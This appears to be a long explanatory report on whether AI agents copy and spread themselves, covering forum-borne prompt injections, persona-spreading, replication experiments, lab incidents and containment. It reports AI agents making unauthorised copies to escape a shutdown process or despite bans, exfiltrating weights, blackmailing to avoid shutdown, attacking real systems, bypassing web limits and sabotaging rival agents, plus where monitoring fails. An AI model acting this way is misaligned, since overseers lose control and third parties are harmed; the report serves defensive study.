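Moltbook, a forum that opened on January 28, 2026, had conditions that could let harmful instructions spread between agents. Tens of thousands of agents read each other's posts, many ran on OpenClaw, and many could install skills or run commands. 10a Labs examined 228,684 posts from the forum's first 17 days and classed 18% as harmful. Most of these were only hostile or manipulative in tone, and the researchers warn that their manipulative category may be too broad. They classed 3,378 posts, 1.5% of the total, as explicitly malicious. Some of these urged agents to install untrusted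 skills or tried to get their passwords and keys.

A few accounts did much of this. Two accounts, probably run by one operator, produced 7,179 spam posts in a day, about 5,000 of them in a single minute. Some of the posts contained a prompt injection meant to get upvotes and follows from agents. This is a weak form of self-copying, because an agent that complies makes the post more visible to other agents.

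But 10a Labs measured what agents could have read, not how they responded. We therefore can't tell from its data whether one agent in 10,000 obeyed a malicious post, which would make Moltbook mostly a nuisance, or one in ten did, which would make it a disaster that nobody noticed.

### How much of Moltbook was people?

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to be developing their own culture. They discussed their consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. If those ideas had really passed from agent to agent, that would be the best example so far of spread outside a laboratory.

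Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of it. Security researchers had already found that about 17,000 people owned the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A badly secured database also let anyone post as any agent.

Li used the timing of posts to tell the agents from the people. An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook typically wakes every four hours or more, looks at the forum and decides whether to post. Its posts should therefore come at fairly regular intervals, while a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had regular timing, 54.8% had irregular timing, and the rest fell in between. Li takes irregular timing as a sign of human influence. None of six viral themes began with an agent that looked clearly autonomous.

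Li's conclusion is plausible, but the timing evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts selectively will also have irregular timing. Li found no significant association between the timing of posts and either their content or the profiles of the agents' owners.

That leaves as the main check a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that agents with irregular timing came back first, as you would expect if people were running them. Elsewhere, though, the paper contradicts this by explaining a rise in regular posting as the result of scheduled agents returning before people did.

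The six themes are also weak evidence. If 15.3% of agents were autonomous and each theme had started with an agent picked at random, there would be a 37% chance that none of the six started with an autonomous one.

Li also found that 91% of the posts and comments on these themes were new posts rather than replies, and interprets this as people broadcasting ideas rather than agents passing them on. But agents that picked up an idea and started their own threads would produce the same pattern. The safest conclusion is that Moltbook provides no good evidence of ideas spreading among agents by themselves, and that people wrote or prompted an unknown but probably large share of the content that made it famous.

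### People who pass on personas

People can also do most of the spreading. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot users who came to believe they had awakened a conscious persona in their chatbot. Many then posted on its behalf. Some shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", which hold enough information about one particular persona to restart it later or on another company's model. A spore works much like the persona and memory files of an OpenClaw assistant, except that a person has to paste it in.

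Lopez found almost no examples from before January 2025, then a sudden rise in April. Nearly all seemed to start with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The personas talked about similar themes, including spirals, recursion, consciousness and rights for AI. Lopez thinks most of these relationships did some harm, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, though some seemed harmless or even helpful.

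This evidence comes from one person reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. It is enough to show that people did pass these texts around. But the essay gives no count of confirmed cases and no comparison group, and it would miss people who kept their persona private. Lopez also tried a few seeds on a newer model and found that about half produced the right sort of character. R can't be estimated because nobody knows how many readers tried a seed, or how many of those then posted their own.

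One reader objected to the word "parasitic". The reader argued that if people repost a persona's messages because they believe it is a conscious being in trouble, they are acting out of misguided kindness, and calling them infected hosts doesn't explain why they do it. The reader compared this to describing Christianity as a text that copies itself through people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that something can be a parasite even if its host is happy to help it.

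The objection matters in practice, whatever one thinks of the word. If belief drives the copying, what people learn about chatbots will affect R, and treating users as passive carriers would miss one of the best ways to lower it. Lopez's own account supports this, since users most often stopped after the persona told them a lie that was too blatant.

*Persona Parasitology* takes the biological comparison further. It argues that the underlying pattern of text and ideas is what replicates, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the pattern that produces it spreads in a harmful way. The essay also predicts that personas that spread through public posts should tend to be more harmful than those that depend on a long private relationship, because a private persona needs its user to stay well enough to keep talking, while a public one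 needs the user only long enough to post.

The essay set late 2026 as the time to check whether distinct strains had appeared for different routes. It says that continued uniformity would count against strong selection, although there may have been too few generations for strains to diverge if the phenomenon stayed small. A fair test would need systematic counts of cases in 2025 and 2026, and Lopez's survey doesn't provide one for 2025.

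In a laboratory experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues used mutation and selection to find messages that spread well among agents. Whatever idea they started with, the successful messages tended to fill up with talk of consciousness, persistence, resonance and echoes, much like the posts Lopez collected. The researchers suggest that models may associate such language with the spread of ideas. It's also possible that the models had learned it from the Reddit posts, which some users wrote partly in the hope that future models would train on them.

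### People who host agents on purpose

Some people want agents to spread. In early 2026, an entrepreneur with a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who skip or leave college, promoted Automaton, a project to create agents that would earn money to pay for themselves, copy themselves and operate without human control. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, tried to explain why this was a bad idea, apparently without success.

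A volunteer like this removes many of the obstacles an agent faces when copying itself. The volunteer can pass the phone check, provide a payment card and restart the agent when it crashes. An experiment that tests whether an agent can open an account alone will therefore underestimate how far it could get with a willing helper.

Deliberate release also does not fit the definition of spread neatly, because the owner authorises every copy in advance and gives up the ability to stop them. The effect on everyone else is the same as if the release had been accidental.

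People may help an agent spread because they hope to make money, want attention, or think that agents deserve freedom. Lopez worries about these personas but invites users to submit theirs for an archive, and would like to run them in a community if funding allows. The project is cautious and takes the personas' possible welfare seriously, but it shows that someone can choose to host a persona without being deceived.

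### Fast carriers and stubborn ones

Automatic carriers are much faster than people. In a sample run from the AgentWorm study, a newly infected assistant began passing the instruction on within two minutes. On a forum that agents visit every four hours, a generation might take four hours, and at R = 1.2 the number of affected agents would double in about 15 hours. *Persona Parasitology* supposes that a generation takes days to weeks when people are the carriers.

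A change to OpenClaw's default settings could protect many assistants at once, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default. But people are harder to stop with a technical fix because they can resist it. When Reddit moderators removed posts by personas, some users founded their own forums. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, such posts fell off noticeably, but other users campaigned to bring the model back and succeeded within days.

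People can also repair a garbled message, explain it to a sceptical friend or move it to a company that hasn't blocked it. But they have to stay motivated, and may stop if they get bored or embarrassed. An assistant with a bad instruction in its memory file doesn't depend on motivation. In 90 AgentWorm tests that restarted an infected assistant five times, no assistant removed the instruction.

People and AI agents can spread a persona together. A user might copy one from a forum into an OpenClaw assistant, which could then post it to other agents day and night. The user would get the persona past barriers that stop software, and the assistant would spread it faster than a person could. *Persona Parasitology* points out that a pattern that no longer needs people to spread it is under no pressure to leave them unharmed.

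## Do agents copy themselves without being told to?

Most of the copying described so far began with an instruction. Researchers told the Palisade and Toronto agents to spread, and the AgentWorm messages contained instructions for assistants to pass them on. But an agent might also copy itself because a copy would help with some unrelated job. There is much less evidence about how often agents do this than about whether they can.

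### Why almost any goal might favour copying

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the classic argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't win games while it is off, so if it plans ahead it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Without special precautions, Omohundro argued, it would resist shutdown, break into other computers and copy itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that agents with very different goals will find some of the same means useful, such as staying in operation.

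An agent can make its job more likely to get done by copying itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that the job takes a month and the agent's server has a 10% chance of failing before the end. Without a copy, the agent finishes 90% of the time. With a copy on a second server that fails independently at the same rate, the job gets done 99% of the time.

But copying can also get an agent stopped. If the owner has a 20% chance of noticing the unauthorised copy and shuts down both agents when she does, the chance of finishing falls to 79%. When the chance of discovery is above 9%, even an agent that cares only about its job does better without a copy. An agent that can hide its copy well still benefits from copying, so the argument for copying becomes more worrying as agents become more capable.

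The argument also depends on the agent having a goal that shutdown would harm. A refund request is a weak example, because it takes a few minutes and the owner will restart the assistant if it crashes halfway. An instruction to watch for price drops all year fits better. The argument also assumes that the agent's goal leaves out its owner's wishes. If the agent aims to do the job within the limits its owner has set, making an unauthorised copy is a failure, even if it helps with the job. Developers try to train models to work within such limits, with mixed results.

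Later work has made the argument more precise without settling it. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that in certain simplified environments, the best plan for most possible goals keeps more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The proof assumes perfect planners with goals drawn from all possible goals, but language models plan imperfectly and their goals aren't random. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) also considered agents with randomly chosen desires, and found a bias towards choices that leave more choices later but no general bias towards self-preservation. The theory is a good reason to run tests, but it can't predict how often a particular model will copy itself.

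### Agents that expect to be replaced

Some tests gave the agent an obvious reason to protect itself. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that they would be replaced. A year later, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a simulation to prevent its shutdown.

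Such behaviour seems to fit Omohundro's argument, but Anthropic has another explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. On this account, the model was continuing a familiar kind of story. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way.

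If models copy themselves because they reason well about their goals, better planners should do it more, even in dull settings that don't resemble fiction. If they are imitating stories, the behaviour should depend on how dramatic the scene is, and training on different text should reduce it. Tests in dull settings are therefore better for distinguishing the two explanations.

### A busy service

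In the best-known test of this kind, Zhang and colleagues had agents keep a busy service fast. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines with software that starts, stops and counts copies of each service. The researchers told each agent to watch the length of its queue and its response time, and to take "appropriate measures" if either became unhealthy, but didn't mention copying. The agent had an operations manual and permission to change the number of copies.

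The researchers tested 18 models, three of them in two modes, which they count as 21. Each had ten trials. The job required three running copies, and the overuse rate is the share of trials in which an agent exceeded that requirement. A second measure, the aggregate overuse count, adds up the copies made in all ten trials. Despite its name, in this scenario it includes copies that the job needed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 20 without ever exceeding the requirement, because it added exactly two copies in every trial. A combined risk score multiplies the rate of successful copying by an average of the two measures.

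Zhang and colleagues report as their main finding that over half of the models showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. In the busy-service test, 18 of the 21 models copied themselves at least once, 14 made too many copies at least once, and 7 did so in at least half of their trials. Air and colleagues summarise the study as finding that over half of the models attempted to replicate, which understates how many did and blurs the difference between copying and making too many copies. Zhang and colleagues think the danger arises only when an agent's abilities, surroundings and intent combine.

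Much of the excess looks like bad engineering. In one trial, Qwen3-8b picked the first service on a list instead of its own, raised it to five copies and then to ten, and left its own service as overloaded as before. The paper presents this as overuse, but the extra copies were of another service, not of the agent.

Models overshot less often when they reasoned before acting. Qwen3-8b overshot in five of ten trials with reasoning and seven of ten without, and Qwen3-32b in eight with and all ten without. Differences of two trials could easily be chance, but the recorded reasoning suggests how it might reduce overshooting. After adding a copy, Qwen3-8b noted that the figures hadn't improved and considered whether the new copy was taking traffic yet. Without that check, an agent reading delayed figures will keep adding copies after the problem is fixed.

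The researchers then told four of the models that they were not permitted to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini did so in two trials, down from nine. Qwen3-32b, without reasoning, still copied itself in nine. The paper says that the Claude models complied perfectly, but its table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still adding its two copies in every trial. An earlier version of the Shanghai report by Liu and colleagues calls this model "consistently conservative" because it never made too many copies, but that description may not fit when all copying is forbidden.

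In a last variation, the ban stayed in place and the agents also learned that failure would lead to their shutdown. o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials, up from two, and overshot in two, up from none. Zhang and colleagues see a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. One more trial in ten is far too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the other three models copied themselves as often as before.

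### A service that something keeps shutting down

The second scenario put more pressure on the agent. An automatic process kept reducing the number of running copies to free up resources, while the agent's "primary mission" was to keep its service continuously available. Liu and colleagues present this as the new self-replication test in their February 2026 report. Their results for the 21 models match those of Zhang and colleagues, so the two papers describe the same experiment and don't independently confirm each other.

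The process soon removed any copies added to the original service. To complete the task, an agent had to set up a new service with at least three copies, which the process would not remove. Seven of the 21 did this at least once.

| Model | Busy service: copied itself | Busy service: made too many | Shrinking service: copied itself | Shrinking service: set up a separate service | Shrinking service: made too many |
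|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The order of Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b seems to reverse between the two scenarios. A model's restraint in one job may be a poor predictor of its restraint in another, but I wouldn't trust Qwen's aggregate count of zero. The paper's formula would give at least eight, because Qwen made at least one copy in eight of its ten trials. In one of those trials, it kept raising its service to nine copies as the process removed them.

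The results should still worry anyone who runs such a cluster, because the automatic process had a legitimate purpose and several agents defeated it by moving out of its reach. But an agent didn't need any wish to survive to do this. Its instructions were to keep the service running, and the researchers scored a successful escape as completing the task. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate service that worked, saw that the original was still shrinking, and set up another. This looks more like checking the wrong service than trying to survive.

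The copies did not spread in either scenario, since each ran on a cluster whose software could list and stop it. Zhang and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding copies indefinitely on a user's own cluster, but they give no source or details. The models they tested are now old. Liu and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, for other risks, but report results for this scenario only for the older models.

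### What AISI has seen

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says there is not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, although their ability to do so has risen sharply. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, went further, saying that no tested model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

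The broader statement is now out of date. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Agents were doing a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access and without the usual filters against misuse. An agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol.

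In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The decisions in the nine runs were therefore not independent, so a rate of one in five would be misleading.

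AISI says this happened "without specific prompting" and that the agents acted to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real. It reports no self-copying, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. So, going by its public statements, it is still true that nobody at AISI has seen an agent spontaneously try to replicate.

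How reassuring this is depends on how many chances agents have to copy themselves. If 1,000 independent runs produce no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. By October, 10 million people had set up Muse accounts, and 0.3% of their assistants would be 30,000. Test conditions also matter. AISI found its most serious misbehaviour in a hard task with an open internet connection, and many earlier tests had neither.

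### Going past a restriction to finish the job

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in the company's own tests. In four cases, Claude models got into real companies' systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. The error doesn't fully explain the attacks, because when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. But Anthropic also reports that the models never deviated from trying to solve their exercises, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task.

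The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. The scan looked for signs of internet access, not copying, but an agent that copied itself to an outside server would probably have left such signs.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. It also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

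None of these actions is replication or spread, but running commands on somebody else's server is one of the stages of copying a whole model, and Claude got that far while doing an ordinary task. If putting a copy on that server had been the easiest way to finish, it is hard to see why an agent that had already ignored one restriction would have stopped at the next.

### Three agents and one server

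Sometimes the obstacle is another agent. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers set up contests between agents running on the same model. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes one contest in which three agents had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. Only one version could run at the end, and the agents didn't know about each other at first.

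When their work kept disappearing, the agents assumed sabotage and retaliated. They wrote scripts that shut down their rivals' programs, then scripts that came back after a rival deleted them. Some agents locked the others out of the machine. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that this could harm real colleagues, but reasoned that otherwise the three agents would overwrite each other's work forever.

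TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* describes the scripts as self-replicating malware. The term is fair, but only the scripts copied themselves, and the number of agents stayed at three. This was also not a case of spread, because the agents were using scripts that were hard to stop to protect their work.

Each model had 120 runs. With Mythos 5, 98% of these fights ended in a truce, in which the agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in. But Mythos 5 also did most of the damage in AISI's tests, so these truces don't guarantee that it will show restraint elsewhere.

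### What would count as unprompted?

Suppose the woman with the television finds a copy of her assistant on a server she never asked for. If she had told the assistant to make sure she never missed a price drop, it made the copy to pursue her goal, though she would still be right to complain. If she had also told it not to rent servers, it broke her rule to do its job. If the copy didn't help with any task she had given it, something else must have caused it, perhaps a prompt injection or what Anthropic calls a model's "own motivation".

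People use "unprompted" for three kinds of self-copying, which makes the evidence sound more contradictory than it is. Laboratory tests have documented well that agents copy themselves as a means to complete an assigned task. Agents have also copied themselves despite a ban, but only in small tests where the ban was ambiguous. Copying for no assigned purpose is the rarest kind, and the closest examples come from scenarios that strongly encouraged it.

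A better test of self-preservation would have the automatic process threaten the agent's own service in some runs and, in others, an unrelated service that the agent had been told to keep available. If agents rescued both equally often, the instruction would explain their behaviour, but if they worked harder to save themselves, something beyond the instruction would be involved. The Shanghai experiment only tested threats to the agent's own service.

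The motive may not matter much to the owner, because an unauthorised copy is equally hard to find whether a survival drive or a badly worded task led the agent to make it. If agents rarely copied themselves, outbreaks would start less often, but the reproduction number wouldn't necessarily be lower once one had started. Even if only one assistant in a million ever copied itself, its copy would start with the same instructions and memory that had led the first assistant to do it.

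### When a person starts it

Whether agents copy themselves without being told to doesn't matter if somebody launches a spreading agent on purpose. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release by people and replication on an agent's own initiative as separate threats, and point out that self-spreading malware is already routine. An attacker needs only a model that follows instructions, and can choose an open-weight model and train away its refusals.

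The attacker also needs to give the instruction only once. In the Palisade chain across four countries, each copy passed the original instruction on to the next. AISI found no spontaneous attempts, which is reassuring about accidental self-copying but should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often people will deliberately instruct agents to copy themselves.

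## Containment and monitoring

An outbreak eventually dies out if defenders keep the reproduction number, R, below 1, even if some copying still succeeds. This is true whether a criminal or a careless instruction started the outbreak. Defenders can lower R by reducing how often a copy tries to make another, how likely each try is to succeed, or how long each copy runs.

### What each defence reduces

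Narrow permissions reduce the number of times an agent tries to copy itself. An assistant that can read mail and browse the web but can't start software on another machine can't try to copy itself there. If its owner wants it to do more, she can require her approval for anything it installs, sends or buys. Both measures apply only to the assistant she set up, not to copies running on a new harness.

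Isolating machines from one another limits how far an agent can spread, as long as the network equipment enforces the separation. In the Toronto experiment, every copy could try the other 32 machines. If the network had been split into groups of five with no route between them, each copy could have tried only four, and the outbreak could not have left the first group.

Patching, or installing updates that fix known flaws, lowers the chance that an attempt to spread succeeds. Patches need to be installed quickly because attackers who use a newly published flaw mostly start within days. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from the security company Rapid7. Many repairs take much longer. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms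 were at least 90 days old.

A typical repair may take less than three months, because the list includes only flaws that are still open. A flaw fixed in two days drops off, but unfixed flaws can stay for years, so old ones pile up even at a company that repairs nine in ten promptly. An agent needs only one of the remaining flaws to get in.

Short-lived credentials also make attempts fail, since a stolen key may have expired by the time a copy uses it. The defence against instructions that spread from one assistant to another is to treat outside text as information and never as an order. In the AgentWorm trials, telling the model to do this helped only a little, while a sandbox that discarded changes to the agent files stopped the spread completely.

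Detection and shutdown shorten a copy's life. Some copies also fail on their own, because the program crashes or the agent loses access to the machine. In RepliBench, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, the leading models were good at obtaining computing hardware but had trouble keeping access to it. Newer models are probably better at this, so defenders shouldn't count on copies failing on their own.

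### Two partial defences

Suppose each copy makes two attempts a day, one attempt in ten succeeds, and somebody stops each copy after ten days. (These figures are invented.) Each copy then makes 20 attempts and produces two new copies, so R = 2.

Faster patching cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 10% to 6%, which lowers R to 1.2. Better monitoring alone also lowers R to 1.2, by cutting a copy's life from ten days to six. The outbreak still grows with either defence alone, but these two modest improvements are enough to stop it when combined. Each copy then makes 12 attempts with a 6% chance of success, so R = 0.72, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of 3.6 agents in total before it dies out.

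The calculation assumes that the two defences work independently. Suppose instead that 40% of the machines belong to careful companies, which fix every flaw and also do all the new monitoring. Their patching blocks 40% of attempts, which gives R = 1.2 as before. But every surviving copy is on one of the other, unmonitored machines, so the monitoring finds none of them and R stays at 1.2.

Defences probably occur together, since a company that installs updates quickly is also likely to have a security team. Extra monitoring will often do more good on neglected machines than on well-protected ones, though someone has to be willing to pay for it.

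### Signs of copying

Air and colleagues list several signs that a copying agent leaves: large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new programs that serve a model, and network scanning. Which signs appear depends on what the agent copies.

An agent that copies its weights to another machine has to move a lot of data. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade trials filled about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to send over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second. Someone at an accounting firm might well notice a transfer that size, but it would stand out less at a company that develops AI, where employees move files this large all the time.

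The copy then has to run, so a machine that normally does little at night may suddenly be busy. An employee who schedules a long job for the evening causes the same pattern. Air and colleagues make this point about AI companies, where model transfers and inference servers are routine.

A copied assistant that buys its inference from a model provider leaves a much smaller trace because its files are small. The more useful sign is a machine that starts sending requests to a provider for the first time. However, an employee who installs a writing tool produces the same traffic, and this sign will become less informative as more ordinary programs rely on models.

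The main sign to look for in hijacked household devices is contact between them. A television box normally connects to the servers of its maker and a few video services, and has little reason to exchange data with boxes in strangers' homes. If several boxes run one model together, as in Anthropic's experiment, they have to exchange results for every fragment of text they produce. This sign isn't conclusive, because games, video calls and file sharing also connect homes directly.

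An alarm for self-copying is less useful where normal work involves many large transfers. Suppose the alarm goes off for 90% of real copying and 1% of harmless large transfers. A company that develops AI might make 10,000 such transfers a year, which would produce 100 false alarms. If an agent copies itself there once that year, any given alarm has less than a 1% chance of being the real one. The alarm would be close to useless, because staff who have dismissed dozens of alarms are likely to dismiss the next. The same alarm would be very good at an accountant's office with 20 large transfers a year, where it would give a false alarm about once in five years.

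Monitoring works better when it combines several signs. Large transfers and new model servers are both common, but it is much rarer for one machine to receive a large transfer, start serving a model and begin scanning its neighbours within an hour. An agent that copies its whole model produces these events in that order, so an alert after the first two might come early enough to prevent the next copy.

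None of this helps with an instruction that spreads among assistants, because no model moves and no new program starts. The evidence is in the text. An owner could compare her assistant's files with the versions she last approved, and a company that hosts millions of assistants could check whether the same unfamiliar sentence has appeared in thousands of memory files in one week.

A search of records can miss incidents if it leaves some records out. When Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests, it found only three of the four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August 2026 while preparing material for METR. They contained the fourth case, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for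 about seven months.

### How long a copy might last

The ten-day detection time that Air and colleagues cite comes from Mandiant's 2024 report, and detection has since slowed. In Mandiant's investigations during 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026*, 2026). Mandiant links the rise to intruders who hide for long periods, often in edge devices, which sit at the border of a network and usually lack standard monitoring.

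The 14-day median is at best a rough guide to how long a copying agent would go undetected. It describes human intruders, in cases serious enough for somebody to call in Mandiant, and those cases vary widely. Mandiant contrasts criminals who aim for immediate damage with spies who try to stay as long as they can. An agent that fills a network with large transfers might be detected as quickly as the criminals, while a quiet copy on a router might last as long as the spies.

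To stop growth, defenders have to shut down the average copy in less time than it takes to produce a new one. In the Palisade chain across four countries, each step took about 54 minutes. At this pace, a copy that ran for 14 days would make more than 370 others. A real agent would spread more slowly because it would have to find its own targets. But if agents became able to find targets in minutes, people could not respond quickly enough. Software would have to disconnect suspicious machines without waiting for human approval, which would sometimes cut off machines doing legitimate work.

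Zhou and Freeman expect copies to spread much more slowly on household devices, with a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every three days when nobody removed any, each copy would make a new one about every 4.3 days. Shutting down copies after four days on average would then end the outbreak. If shutdown took 14 days on average, R would be about 3.2.

Fourteen days may also be too optimistic for a television box. Unlike companies, households don't have staff to look for intruders. The owner of an infected box may notice only that films stutter and put up with it until the box breaks.

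Slow growth does give defenders time to discover the outbreak, though, which is easier than finding every copy. Once somebody has examined one infected device, others know what to look for. With a doubling time of three days, an outbreak that started on one device would have spread to only about 25 after two weeks. A few people could clean up an outbreak that small, but with so few devices infected, finding it that early would take a lot of luck.

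### Who can shut a copy down

Several parties can stop a copy, but no single one can stop every kind.

| | Assistant's files on a rented server, with bought inference | Whole model on a rented GPU | Whole model on hijacked devices | Instruction passed between assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the original | If it uses her accounts | If it uses her accounts | Only on devices she owns | Her own assistant only |
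| Hosting company | Yes, on its own machines | Yes, on its own machines | No | Only assistants it hosts |
| Model provider | Yes, until the copy finds another provider | No | No | Yes, for assistants that use its models |
| Payment services | If it pays by card | If it pays by card | No | No |
| Network operators | Partly | Partly | Partly | Hardly at all |

The owner can often act fastest, because she needs nobody's permission to cancel her keys and delete her servers. She can't close an account that a copy has opened in its own name, but she knows the assistant's name, instructions and writing style, so she may be the best source of information for the companies that can close it.

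A hosting company can stop anything that runs on its machines, including a copy with its own weights, no matter whose name is on the account. Hosts could look for servers that send frequent requests to a model provider, but customer-service chatbots do that too, so many hosts will probably act only after a complaint.

The model provider receives the text of every request, so it can learn more than a host can from traffic and processor use. It can close one account or refuse every request that contains a particular persona. It can also filter out an instruction that passes between assistants, or train the model to ignore it. However, it has no control over an open-weight model that somebody else is running.

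Even a stolen copy of one of the largest models would be fairly easy to find. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, 5 trillion parameters would fill 10 terabytes, and holding them in memory would take 125 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Such a copy would need a data centre, which could be traced through its operator, its electricity bills or the small number of companies that supply data centres.

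Payment services can cut off a copy's money, but a server already paid for through the end of the month may keep running until then. If a copy pays in cryptocurrency, the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money can still refuse to serve the copy, and many check their customers' identities. These measures don't affect a hijacked television box, because its owner pays for the electricity and internet connection.

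That leaves network operators as the main hope for household devices. An internet provider can see that a customer's connection is in constant contact with hundreds of other homes, and it can block that traffic or tell the customer to unplug the box. But each provider can do this only for its own customers, and cutting off a family's internet because of a $55 box is a drastic step. Blocking the traffic leaves the copy running, although it can no longer reach anything. Operators have fewer good options against a copied assistant. They could block the server's address, but they can't block a popular model provider without cutting off everyone else who uses it.

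Containment can work even if some hosting companies don't cooperate. Suppose each copy of an agent would produce three more on average (R = 3), and copies choose at random among four hosts. If three of the hosts reliably reject them, R falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. But agents can leave notes for their successors. If a note named the host that accepts copies, they would all go there and R would return to about 3. The strictness of the most lenient host may then matter more than the average strictness.

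### Emotet

The shutdown of Emotet shows what a well-organised operation can achieve against software that spreads. Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and grew into a large botnet, whose operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. It spread mostly through email attachments, and several hundred servers controlled the infected machines.

In January 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries acted together against the Emotet botnet. They seized servers and made arrests, and infected computers began contacting machines that the police controlled. In April, the police used this connection to remove Emotet from the computers that still had it. By November, however, another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing a new version of Emotet on machines it already controlled.

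The takedown was worthwhile because it nearly eliminated Emotet for about ten months. It removed the copies, but the code still existed, people still wanted to use it, and office workers still opened attachments, so nothing prevented R from rising above 1 again after Emotet returned.

Any clean-up of copying agents would have the same limitation. If an outbreak doubles every three days, removing 99% of the copies in one afternoon sets it back by only 20 days. That could be long enough to fix the flaw the agent was using or to warn device owners, but the clean-up will have a lasting effect only if somebody uses the time to do so.

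Copied assistants that buy inference should be easier to shut down than the Emotet botnet was. They depend on model providers much as Emotet's infected computers depended on its servers. Police had to seize those servers from criminals, but a large model provider would probably help willingly.

Agents that carry their own weights would be harder to contain, because there are no central servers to seize. Defenders might be able to disable all the copies through a flaw in a shared harness, but they would need luck and, in many countries, legal permission to access other people's machines. Emotet needed people to bring it back, whereas a capable agent might restart the outbreak by itself from a single copy that the clean-up missed.

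### Would ordinary security be enough?

In 2024, METR saw no decisive barrier to the multiplication of rogue agents, which it described as agents that obtain their own resources and evade shutdown. After his group's trials, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, warned that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" (quoted in Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). The Palisade paper warns that "there is no single off switch" once an agent has left its original machines and is copying itself.

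Several security specialists are much less worried. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert who breaks into systems to test them, told *The Guardian* that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He expects the results to look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also thinks that sending 100 gigabytes for every newly hacked machine would give the agent away.

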